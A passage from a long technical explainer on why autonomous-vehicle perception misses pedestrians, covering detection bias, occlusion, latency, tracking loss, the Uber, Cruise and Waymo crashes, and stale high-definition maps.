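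The researchers also changed the training so that errors on darker-skinned people counted three times as much. At the stricter overlap threshold, the score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. Giving a rare group extra weight therefore need not harm detection of the majority, though most of the gap remained, narrowing from 6.3 to 5.1 points.

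In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed 38.6% of darker-skinned and 31.1% of lighter-skinned pedestrians. A King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), publicised the finding. YOLOX and RetinaNet accounted for nearly all of the 7.5-point difference. The average gap among the other six detectors was about 0.2 points.

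The revised version replaced the 7.5-point gap with an overall gap of 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant. The large differences for YOLOX and RetinaNet also disappeared. In dry weather, for example, YOLOX missed 3.5% of darker-skinned people and 4.2% of lighter-skinned people.

The revision is also not fully independent of the 2019 work, because it used skin-tone labels that Wilson and colleagues had collected. It leaves the question open for dark roads, because the four specialised detectors missed about 84% of both groups in the 2023 night results, and when detectors miss nearly everyone, the test cannot show much difference between groups.

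Later papers have also misreported the 2019 findings. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites them as showing 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. But the 2.8-point gap covers day and night together, and at night the darker-skinned group scored higher.

### Posture and partly hidden bodies

Khoshkdahan and colleagues' own experiment is much larger, covering 194,909 pedestrians taller than 60 pixels from 31 European cities. Human annotators had marked 17 points on each body, such as the knees and wrists, and recorded whether each was visible. The researchers used these points to classify posture automatically, then tested eight detectors. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average.

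The miss rate was an average of 21 percentage points higher when a point on the lower body was hidden, compared with 12 for the arms and shoulders and 5 for the head. The lower body is also the part that a parked car hides. The study examined each body point separately, but a pedestrian with a hidden ankle often has a hidden knee too, so the 21-point increase cannot be attributed to any single joint.

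Posture had smaller effects. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or bent, which suggests that standing people are harder to detect than walking ones. For people seen from the side, as those crossing the road usually are, the miss rate was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away.

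The pedestrians' size in the image does not explain these differences. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the tests using only pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, every difference kept its direction and changed by less than 1.5 points.

Rarity alone does not explain the gaps in detection. Three quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows, yet the detectors missed them 4.9 percentage points more often than those with bent elbows. A bent arm may give the body a more distinctive outline. Balancing the number of training images for each posture might therefore leave some gaps.

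The choice of detector also mattered. The last two columns of the next table give the percentage-point increase in the share of pedestrians missed when the left ankle was hidden rather than visible, and when the person was seen from the side rather than from behind.

| Detector | All pedestrians missed | Left ankle hidden | Side view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | +6.4 | +2.5 |
| F2DNet | 11.4% | +11.7 | +4.8 |
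| YOLOv12-S, general training | 19.8% | +32.7 | +3.7 |
| YOLOv12-S, further trained on CityPersons | 22.9% | +20.9 | +7.9 |

After further training on street images, a hidden ankle raised YOLOv12-S's miss rate by much less than before, but a side view raised it by twice as much, and the overall miss rate rose slightly. Detecting all three changes requires checking the overall miss rate and the results for both subgroups.

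### Wheelchair users and people on the ground

A wheelchair user sits lower than a standing adult, and the chair covers part of the legs. The findings on children and hidden legs suggest that detectors would miss wheelchair users more often, but this inference could be wrong, since the distinctive shape of a large wheel might help detection. Li and colleagues left disability out of their comparison because they could not identify it consistently in images from vehicle cameras.

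The available datasets are small or come from settings other than streets. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) introduced street images with 942 boxes around people with disabilities, but that category combines wheelchairs, walkers, scooters, crutches and canes. According to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), a larger dataset has more than 17,000 images of people with and without mobility aids, but it covers only indoor places such as hospitals.

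Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, collected 467 test images showing different kinds of wheelchair. Their networks classified the type of chair well in clear images but did worse under strong blur. This classification is useful for a vehicle that has to carry the chair. But each image was already known to contain a wheelchair, so the study doesn't measure how often a detector would miss a wheelchair user in the road.

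People who are crouching or lying down are also difficult to detect, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not test these postures. Some pedestrian detectors set the width of a person's box to about 0.41 times its height. A person lying across the road has roughly the opposite proportions. If an upright box and a flat one of the same size share a centre, their intersection over union is only 0.26, below the 0.5 needed for a match. A detector limited to upright boxes would therefore fail to match the person, even if it responded strongly to them. A detector without this limit still needs training examples of people on the ground.

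### Reflective clothing at night

Clothing that helps drivers see pedestrians can interfere with automatic emergency braking, the driver assistance feature that brakes when a crash is imminent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested this on a track and published the results in January 2025. Three ordinary cars approached a pedestrian dummy in the dark at 25 mph. Two often failed to slow when the dummy wore reflective strips, while the third avoided the dummy in nearly every run.

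Reflective strips on clothing send headlight beams back towards the car, so a camera may record a few very bright bands and almost nothing of the body between them. A human driver recognises the bands as a person, partly from their movement, but a network that has seen few such images may not. Road workers and emergency crews wear these strips because they stand near traffic, often at night.

The IIHS tested particular production cars, and its result does not apply directly to a robotaxi. Emergency braking systems typically rely on a camera, radar or both, and their makers set them to brake only when a crash is very likely, by the system's estimate. A robotaxi usually also has lidar and plans its path around objects continuously. Reflective material can cause problems for lidar too, because a very strong return can saturate the receiver and blur an object's outline. A robotaxi's maker would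 need to run the same test on the complete vehicle.

### Objects outside the label list

A conventional detector is closed-set, meaning it can report only the classes on a fixed list. No list covers everything found on roads, which can include fallen ladders, escaped horses and people in carnival costumes. Hodge and colleagues call the underlying error the closed-world assumption, the belief that data encountered in deployment will come from the same distribution as the training data.

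What happens to an unlisted object depends partly on how the network calculates its scores. Many networks make the classes compete:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_k is the network's raw value for class k, and the probabilities over all classes j must add up to 1. Suppose that for a sofa on the road, the network outputs −4 for "car" and −6 for each of "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "background". All four values are low because the sofa resembles none of the classes, but "car" still receives a probability of 71%, so the vehicle might predict that the sofa will move like a car.

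Other networks score each class separately, as in the earlier fog example. In such a network, the same sofa scores only 0.018 for "car" and even less for the other classes. The software discards the detection, and the planner treats that part of the road as empty.

Training can make the second outcome more likely. If a training image contains an unlabelled sofa, the network learns to treat the sofa as background, and training on similar images strengthens that error. An "unknown object" class would help only if the rest of the software handled it sensibly, which Uber's did not in the Tempe crash.

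### Detecting obstacles without naming them

Class-agnostic detection looks for anything a vehicle should not hit, without first identifying it. A simple lidar version estimates the road surface, removes the points on it and groups the remaining points into obstacles. It can detect a sofa even if no training image contained one.

The method needs enough lidar points on the object. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres and 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres. A person lying on the road, perhaps 25 centimetres high, might receive one or two rows of points at 50 metres and none at 100 metres. Steam, spray and blowing leaves also return points, so a system that brakes for every small group of points would brake too often. Recognition is still useful for predicting movement, because a child behaves very differently from a traffic cone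 of the same height.

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and estimates the probability that each one contains something solid. The planner then avoids the occupied cells whether or not the software can identify the object. A network can learn to make these estimates from camera images alone if recorded lidar scans show it which cells were occupied during training. The cells can also represent an overhanging load or an open car door, which a single bounding box fits poorly.

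Such networks can still fail on rare objects because they also learn from examples. A grid 80 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6.4 metres high contains 640,000 cells if each cell is a 0.4-metre cube. A person lying on the road fills about five to ten of them. A network could miss that person completely with almost no effect on its average score, a problem similar to the one in the opening example.

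### Open-vocabulary and vision-language detectors

An open-vocabulary detector replaces the fixed label list with written phrases. Training on large numbers of captioned images teaches one network to turn an image region into a list of numbers v, and another to turn a phrase into a list t of the same length. The detector compares them with

s = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

which is close to 1 when the region and phrase match well. An engineer can add "mattress" or "person lying on the road" without labelling new boxes or retraining the network.

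The list is therefore easy to extend, but somebody still has to think of each phrase. Different phrases may also need different score thresholds, and there are few examples for setting the threshold of a rare phrase. Captioned photographs from the web usually show objects large and near the centre, whereas a vehicle must detect objects that are small, partly hidden and far away. General training left YOLOv12-S, for example, especially sensitive to hidden legs.

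A vision-language model can also answer questions about a scene or describe it in sentences. It might recognise that a person is kneeling beside a damaged bicycle, which a single label would not convey. But such models can describe objects that are not there, and large ones may take too long to answer, so a vehicle would still need a faster detector for emergency braking.

Language and vision-language models can also introduce errors after detection. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests whether these models favour some pedestrians over others when deciding whether to yield. A vehicle that detects all pedestrians equally well could still yield to some less often than others.

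Delay matters less when engineers use the models away from the vehicle. Engineers can search recorded drives using phrases such as "child behind a parked car", check the results by hand and add them to the training data. The search will miss some of the rarest scenes, so a test set built this way also needs examples from other sources, such as crash reports and staged scenes on a track.

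## Delayed data and lost tracks inside the vehicle

A detector can correctly find a pedestrian but report them too late, because each detection describes the road as it was a moment earlier. The software also has to track each person from one image to the next, and it can lose someone it has already detected. Both problems arise after the sensors have recorded the scene, so a more accurate detection network may not fix them.

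### How old a measurement is when the brakes respond

In the earlier stopping example, a vehicle traveling at 30 mph started braking 0.5 seconds after a pedestrian appeared. A hypothetical vehicle might use that time as follows.

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image (worst case at ten images a second) | 100 ms | 1.3 m |
| Expose the image, read it out and send it to the computer | 40 ms | 0.5 m |
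| Detect objects | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| Update tracks and predict paths | 30 ms | 0.4 m |
| Plan and send the brake command | 50 ms | 0.7 m |
| Build up force in the brakes | 200 ms | 2.7 m |

Doubling the detection network's speed would save only 40 milliseconds, while a tracker that waits for three matching detections before reporting an object would add 200 milliseconds.

Suppose the whole chain takes 0.3 seconds longer than planned. The vehicle covers another 4.0 metres before it brakes. If it would otherwise have stopped just short of the pedestrian, it now hits them at about 7.5 m/s, or 17 mph. The impact speed is

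v_impact = √(2avΔt)

where a is the deceleration, v the initial speed and Δt the extra delay. Because of the square root, the first tenth of a second does the most damage. On its own, it produces an impact at 4.3 m/s, more than half the speed that results from a delay three times as long. If the extra delay exceeds 0.96 seconds, the vehicle reaches the pedestrian before it has begun to brake.

### Sensors with different clocks

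Fusion treats camera, lidar and radar readings as describing the same moment, but the sensors rarely measure at exactly the same time. A spinning lidar that makes ten turns a second takes 0.1 seconds to scan its surroundings, and at 30 mph the vehicle moves 1.3 metres in that time. Without a correction, the last points would be 1.3 metres out of line with the first.

Motion compensation removes this error. The software uses wheel speeds and inertial sensors to work out how far the vehicle moved between each measurement and a common reference time, then shifts each point by that amount. This corrects only for the vehicle's own movement. A cyclist who crosses the road at 6 m/s moves 0.3 metres in the 50 milliseconds that might separate a lidar reading from a camera image. To correct for the cyclist's movement, the software also needs the cyclist's speed from the tracker.

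All of these corrections depend on accurate timestamps. If a vehicle is turning at 30 degrees a second and the software dates its camera images 50 milliseconds too late, the direction of every object is wrong by 1.5 degrees, or about a metre at 40 metres. The lidar points from a pedestrian half a metre wide then land on the background beside the pedestrian in the image. The fusion network receives a human shape with the wrong distance and a nearby cluster of points with no human shape, even though both sensors are working normally.

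Errors like this often come from software that records when an image arrived instead of when the camera took it, which leaves out the transfer time. Clocks also drift, and two clocks whose rates differ by 20 parts per million move apart by 72 milliseconds every hour. Engineers therefore have each sensor timestamp its own readings and synchronise the sensors' clocks over the vehicle's network, commonly with the Precision Time Protocol, which can keep them within a small fraction of a millisecond of each other. Software can compensate for a known delay, so an old image with an accurate timestamp may be more useful than a newer one with the wrong time.

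### Late, dropped and frozen images

Processing can also fall behind. Suppose images arrive every 100 milliseconds and the detector takes 120 milliseconds to process each one. If the software queues every image, the hundredth arrives after 10 seconds but its results appear only after 12. The vehicle is then responding to the road as it was two seconds earlier, even though every result is correct for its own image.

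The usual remedy is to keep the newest image and discard the others, so that results are at most 220 milliseconds old when they appear. Dropping an occasional image does little harm, because the tracker can bridge a gap of a tenth of a second. During a long gap, perhaps from a loose cable, the tracker has only its predictions to use.

A frozen input is harder to notice. A camera fault may cause the same image to arrive repeatedly with new timestamps. If the image shows a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead, the detector keeps placing them 30 metres ahead of the vehicle's current position. When the vehicle is travelling at 30 mph, the pedestrian appears to be moving away at the same speed (13.4 m/s), so nothing in the planner's input indicates a need to brake.

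Engineers use several defences, which catch different faults:

- An age limit makes the software reject measurements older than a set time. The right limit depends on speed, since a delay of 0.3 seconds corresponds to 4 metres at 30 mph and 9.4 metres at 70 mph.
- An image counter inside the camera reveals missing and repeated images, provided that the fault occurs after the camera has added the number.
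- A comparison of successive images can reveal a freeze that the counter misses. Random noise in the image sensor makes two real images differ slightly even when the vehicle is waiting at a red light.
- A watchdog is a timer that each program must keep resetting. If a program stops, the timer runs out and the vehicle restarts the program or begins its fallback.

A watchdog that checks only whether the detector is running will not react to a frozen camera, because the detector keeps producing results. But if the watchdog's settings are so strict that a brief processing peak can trigger the fallback, the vehicle may stop in traffic because of a harmless delay.

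### Scoring a detector against the present

Ordinary benchmarks don't account for delay. They compare the detector's boxes with the correct boxes for the same image, however long the detector took, so a network that takes a second scores the same as one that takes a twentieth of a second if their boxes are the same.

Li, Wang and Ramanan proposed an alternative in *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020). Streaming evaluation compares the correct boxes at each moment t with the newest output available at that moment:

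error(t) = L(y(t), ŷ_latest(t))

Here y(t) is the true state of the scene at time t, ŷ_latest(t) is the last result the detector finished by then, and L measures the difference between them. An old result is still compared with the current scene until a new one replaces it.

Delay can have a large effect on pedestrian detection. A box half a metre wide fails the usual overlap test once it is out of place by a third of its width, or 17 centimetres. A person crossing at 1.4 m/s covers that distance in 0.12 seconds. A detector that delivers perfect boxes 0.3 seconds late would therefore miss every such pedestrian in a streaming test, unless it also predicted where they would be.

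Li, Wang and Ramanan found that the best streaming score came from a compromise between accuracy and speed, and that tracking and forecasting made up for part of the delay. They also found that a detector can sometimes reduce its delay by waiting for the next image before it starts processing. Suppose images arrive every 100 milliseconds and each takes 180 milliseconds to process. A detector that starts again as soon as it finishes often begins with an image that is already old, and its newest available result is 310 milliseconds old on average. If it waits each time, the average falls to 280 milliseconds.

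StreamYOLO, a detector from 2022, is a network trained to predict the bounding boxes for the next image. It works best when objects move steadily, and less well when a child suddenly runs into the road, because there is no earlier movement on which to base the prediction.

Streaming scores are also averages, so they give little weight to the moment of first detection, which matters most for braking. If a pedestrian is in view for ten seconds and the detector first reports them 0.3 seconds late, it misses them for only 3% of that time. In the braking example, the same delay turned a safe stop into a 17 mph impact.

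### How a tracker keeps or drops a person

A tracker repeats three steps for every new set of detections. It predicts where each known object should be now, matches the new detections to those predictions, and corrects each track that has a match. A Kalman filter, a standard method, makes the correction as follows:

new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

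K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. If the prediction is uncertain by half a metre and the measurement by a quarter of a metre, K is 0.8, so the new position lies four fifths of the way from the prediction to the measurement.

When a van hides a pedestrian, the tracker has no measurement and can only extend the track at its last speed. The predicted position quickly becomes uncertain because the person may stop or turn around. Many trackers delete a track after a fixed number of images without a match. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes 3.6 seconds to pass a van five metres long, but a tracker that allows five missed images at ten images a second deletes the track after half a second.

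When the pedestrian reappears, the tracker treats them as a new object. If it needs three detections to confirm a track, the planner receives nothing about the pedestrian until 0.2 seconds after the first detection, and a vehicle at 30 mph travels 2.7 metres in that time. The new track also has too little history to estimate the pedestrian's speed well.

A better rule takes into account whether the sensors could have seen the person. Let r be the probability that a tracked person is still there, and p the probability that the detector would find them if they were. After an image with no detection, the probability becomes

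r′ = r(1 − p) / (1 − rp)

With a clear view, the probability p of detecting an object that is present might be 0.9. If the probability r that the object is there starts at 95%, it falls to 66% after one missed detection, 16% after two and 2% after three. If a van blocks the view, p is close to zero, so a missed detection is almost no evidence that the space behind the van is empty, and r hardly changes.

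Keeping tracks for longer has drawbacks. A false detection can make the vehicle slow down for a pedestrian who isn't there, and the system may still predict that a person who has walked into a shop is about to step into the road. The planner can deal with this by slowing gently near uncertain tracks and braking hard only for confirmed ones.

A change of label is a separate problem, because it doesn't indicate whether the object has moved. A tracker can give each track a set of probabilities, such as 50% bicycle, 40% pedestrian and 10% other, and revise them with every image. The track then keeps its position and speed history even if the most likely label changes from "bicycle" to "pedestrian".

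### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

The software in Uber's test vehicle reset its tracking history. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software recorded about a pedestrian before the vehicle hit her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Motion history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Speed estimated | None |
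| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | None | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Since 4.2 | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Lost at each change | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Since 2.6 | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | None | Standing still, partly in the vehicle's lane |
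| 1.2 | Bicycle | None | Along the vehicle's own lane |

The software first lost its estimate of her speed when it switched from radar to lidar. Radar had supplied the estimate at 5.6 seconds, but when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object of unknown speed.

A longer tracking history would not have been enough without a change to path prediction. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had a little history but still predicted that the pedestrian would follow the lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles. In 0.3 seconds, a person walking at normal speed moves only about 40 centimetres, which can be hard to distinguish from an error in the measured position. The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the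 company trained its operators to expect people to cross there.

The planner's late attempt to steer around her also relied on her standing still. Uber's braking limits then added a delay beyond the one-second wait described earlier. The company capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and limited its rate of change to 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the cap, and the impact was 1.2 seconds away. Based on the recorded speeds, braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Uber later raised the rate-of-change limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

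The test vehicle, a Volvo XC90, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the automated system was driving because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, the standard car also avoided a similar dummy or slowed considerably.

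That left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. On a later night with the same lighting, a police officer in the test vehicle could see a person at the roadside 194 metres away. The operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from inside the cars.

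The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. This ranks the operator's failure above the company's, although Uber had designed a system that suppressed automatic braking and relied on the operator to act without a warning. Uber could have anticipated that people supervise reliable automation poorly.

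After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked even if it could only soften an impact. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking active. It then ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. According to Uber's account in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and started controlled braking more than four seconds before that time.

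Uber ran this simulation itself. The new version also contained many changes, so the result cannot show how much the preserved history contributed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second wait, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph at the time.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

A driverless taxi in San Francisco correctly identified a pedestrian and then lost track of her, whereas the Tempe software never identified the woman as a pedestrian. On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck the San Francisco pedestrian and threw her into the path of the taxi, which was operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

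Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that, according to Exponent, the software had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the collision. The Cruise car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her.

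The car then failed to locate her. According to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance industry publication, she had fallen with most of her body, except her legs, outside the lidar's view. The left wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

The car could then have stayed where it was, but its software had classified the frontal impact as a side collision, which called for pulling over. The software had also misjudged the car's position and did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. The car drove forward and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), according to The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didnt think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian*.

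A camera on the left side of the car showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent found no fault in the sensors. Detectors are known to have difficulty with partly hidden bodies, and legs beside a wheel are an extreme case.

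The car had tracked a person directly in front of it and then registered an impact. That was enough to show that moving was dangerous, even without recognising those legs. The lidar did not cover most of the space where she had fallen, so the lack of a detection there was not evidence that the space was empty. In the existence formula, p should have been close to zero, and the system should have kept the track.

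Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another collision. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which analyses the published investigation, attributes the dragging to a manoeuvre meant to reach a minimal risk condition. The manoeuvre relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. A fallback that requires movement is safe only if the software has good evidence that nobody is in the way, including under the car.

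Experts disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the crash. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car had several ways to avoid the first impact, but that its software could not recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian. Cruise paid for Exponent's work, while the critical analysis relies largely on the published findings. A careful driver who saw a pedestrian in front of a moving car would probably slow down without predicting exactly where she would fall. The criticism therefore seems fair as a design standard, though it does not prove that braking would have prevented this impact.

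*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* also suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, the car should wait for remote confirmation before it moves. This simple rule would have prevented the dragging, the second part of the crash, even with the same tracking, impact and location errors. But the software would have to detect that the car might have hit a person, so the rule would need to cover any impact near a recently tracked pedestrian, whichever side of the car the software registered as hit.

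Knowledge of the dragging also spread slowly within Cruise. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the remote assistance contractors seem to have known almost immediately, but the company's crisis team worked it out only early the next morning. Three minutes after the crash, the car had sent a 14-second video that showed the collision but ended before the pullover. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

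### Waymo and a police officer's signal, May 2026

A vehicle can also lose track of an instruction. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car approached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to Waymo's filing for safety recall 26E087, as summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection appeared clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

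A crash report that Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, probably describes the same event, although the public version hides the day. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces it. The crash happened in Austin, Texas, at 10:01 a.m. The Waymo car stopped, waited for the crossing traffic to clear and entered the intersection. A passenger car directed by an officer then entered from the side. The Waymo car slowed to yield, but the front corners of the two cars collided. The report gives the Waymo car's speed as 8 mph and records damage to both cars but no injuries.

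The crash report doesn't mention a signal to stop or a blocked view, so it cannot confirm the explanation in the recall filing. It does record that the car was within its operational design domain, which means Waymo expected its cars to handle an intersection like this one.

The case differs from an ordinary lost track because, once the car had stopped, the officer's order to stay there mattered much more than the officer's position. A measured position becomes less reliable with every second, so software should eventually discard it, but an order to stop remains in force until someone withdraws it. If a system stores the order as a property of the officer's track, it can lose the order when it loses the track.

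One design would store an officer's order to stop separately from the officer's track and hold the car until it detects a signal to proceed. The order would remain in force while traffic blocks the car's view of the officer. If the car can clearly see the place where the officer stood and nobody is there, the officer may have left, and the car can return to the normal traffic rules or ask a remote assistant. A pedestrian tracker also needs to distinguish a blocked view from an empty space. Scenes with several officers are more difficult because one may release a lane that another has stopped, and the software has to work out which signal was meant for the car.

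A car that holds too firmly to an order to stop could also block an intersection that police are trying to clear. This could happen if it mistakes a pedestrian's wave for such an order or misses a brief signal to proceed. Tests should therefore vary how long the officer is out of view and include officers who leave without giving a final signal.

According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November 2026 and filed the recall on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) notes that the recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The update began in mid-September, four months after the crash, according to AutoSpies. Until it reached them, other Waymo cars running the same software could have made the same mistake at any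 intersection where an officer passed out of view.

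## Outdated maps and closed roads

Many automated vehicles use a detailed map that the operator recorded in advance to work out where they are, what lies ahead and which lanes they may use. When a road crew moves a lane or closes a ramp, the map no longer matches the road, and the error can go unnoticed for weeks.

### What a high-definition map contains

An ordinary navigation map represents a road as a line, which may be several metres out of place. A high-definition map records the edges of every lane, typically to within 10 or 20 centimetres. It also stores stop lines, crosswalks, kerbs, the height of the road surface, the direction of travel in each lane and how lanes connect at junctions. It includes the three-dimensional position of each traffic light and the lanes that the light controls.

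A separate layer records how the surroundings appear to the sensors, for example as a cloud of lidar points from buildings, poles and kerbs. The vehicle needs this layer to find its own position, a task called localisation. Satellite positioning is not accurate enough alone, because a lane is only about 3.5 metres wide and the satellite position is often wrong by a few metres, or by more between tall buildings.

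The vehicle starts from a rough position and searches for the exact position and heading, x, at which its current lidar scan best fits the stored points:

minimise Σᵢ |T_x(pᵢ) − mᵢ|²

Here pᵢ is a point in the current scan, T_x places it on the map as if the vehicle were at x, and mᵢ is the nearest stored point. Most versions of this method give little weight to points that fit badly, so a parked lorry does not disturb the result. But snowbanks or a long construction barrier can hide so many stored features that the software computes the wrong position.

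The displacement caused by a small heading error grows with distance. If the vehicle's heading estimate is wrong by half a degree, a mapped stop line 50 metres ahead is 44 centimetres out of place. An outdated map can produce a similar mismatch between the lane lines on the map and those in the camera image. Engineers can often tell the two causes apart because a localisation error shifts everything together, while roadworks move the lane lines but not the buildings.

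### How a map helps and misleads

A map gives an automated vehicle information about the road beyond the range of its sensors. At 65 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and then brakes gently at 3 m/s² travels about 15 metres before braking and 141 metres while braking to a stop, and it needs more room to change lanes in traffic first. If the map shows that the right lane is closed around the next bend, the car can move over early. Maps also record where traffic lights are, so the software can look for them in the right part of the image and is less likely to mistake a shop sign for one.

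These benefits come from treating the map as a prior, which is an estimate of what is likely before the sensors contribute anything. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the lane is closed than if it is open. Suppose the camera detects a few distant orange shapes, an observation with a likelihood ratio of 100. If the software puts the chance of a closure at 1 in 1,000 because the map shows the lane as open, the observation raises it to only 9%. If a report of roadworks nearby has already raised the chance to 20%, the same observation raises it to 96%. In the first case, a second independent observation of the same strength would raise the chance to 91%, but another cone in the same row, seen by the same camera in the same poor light, would not be independent.

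Software can also use the map prior to ignore pedestrians well away from the road, which avoids needless braking. If roadworks have moved the footpath into a former traffic lane, the map still places those pedestrians on the wrong side of the kerb. Uber's software in Tempe had a related limitation, as it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

### How often a map is out of date

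A simple model gives the chance that a stretch of road no longer matches its map. Assume that changes to a segment occur at random at an average rate λ, and that the operator corrects the map at intervals of T. At a time t after the last correction, the chance that at least one change has occurred is

1 − e^(−λt)

A vehicle may arrive at any point in the interval, so the average chance is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

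When λT is small, this is close to λT/2, because a change occurs on average halfway through the interval. With one change a year and an update every 30 days, λT is 0.082 and the result is 4.0%. If a trip covers n independent segments, each stale with probability s, the chance of meeting at least one stale segment is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The table assumes one change a year and 20 segments.

| Update interval | Chance that a segment is stale | Chance that a trip meets a stale segment |
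|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.14% | 2.7% |
| 7 days | 0.95% | 17% |
| 30 days | 4.0% | 56% |
| 90 days | 11% | 91% |

The 30-day figures assume that each correction is current on the day it reaches the vehicle. If the operator takes a further time D to process a survey, the chance becomes

1 − e^(−λD) (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

A two-week processing time raises the share of stale segments from 4.0% to 7.6%, and the chance that a trip includes at least one stale segment from 56% to 79%.

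Real changes also cluster, since one construction project can alter many neighbouring segments. If the 20 changed segments were in two blocks of ten, the chance of meeting any stale segment would fall from 56% to about 8%, but a vehicle that met one would meet ten in a row. Most stale segments are harmless. A repainted arrow seldom matters, but a lane whose traffic direction has been reversed could cause a head-on collision.

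The model covers lasting changes but fits temporary closures poorly. A crew that closes a lane at 10 p.m. and reopens it at 5 a.m. will usually have finished before a monthly update could include the closure. The operator needs a live feed instead, and its accuracy depends on the people who report to it. If the vehicle checks the feed every 15 minutes, a closure goes unnoticed for an average of 7.5 minutes, or 2% of the seven-hour closure. If the contractor reports the closure an hour late, the share rises to 16%, and more frequent checks would barely reduce it.

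### Detecting that the road has changed

A vehicle can also compare the map with its sensor data and flag differences, a task known as map-change detection. Lambert and Hays introduced the first public dataset for this task in *Trust, but Verify* (2021). They searched thousands of hours of driving by an automated fleet in six North American cities for places where the road had changed after the map was made.

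Real road changes were too rare to train a network on, so Lambert and Hays altered the maps, for example by deleting a crosswalk from the map while leaving it in the camera image. Networks trained to notice these mismatches could also detect real changes. The work concentrated on lane markings and crosswalks, so it is weak evidence that such networks would detect a lane closed with cones for one night.

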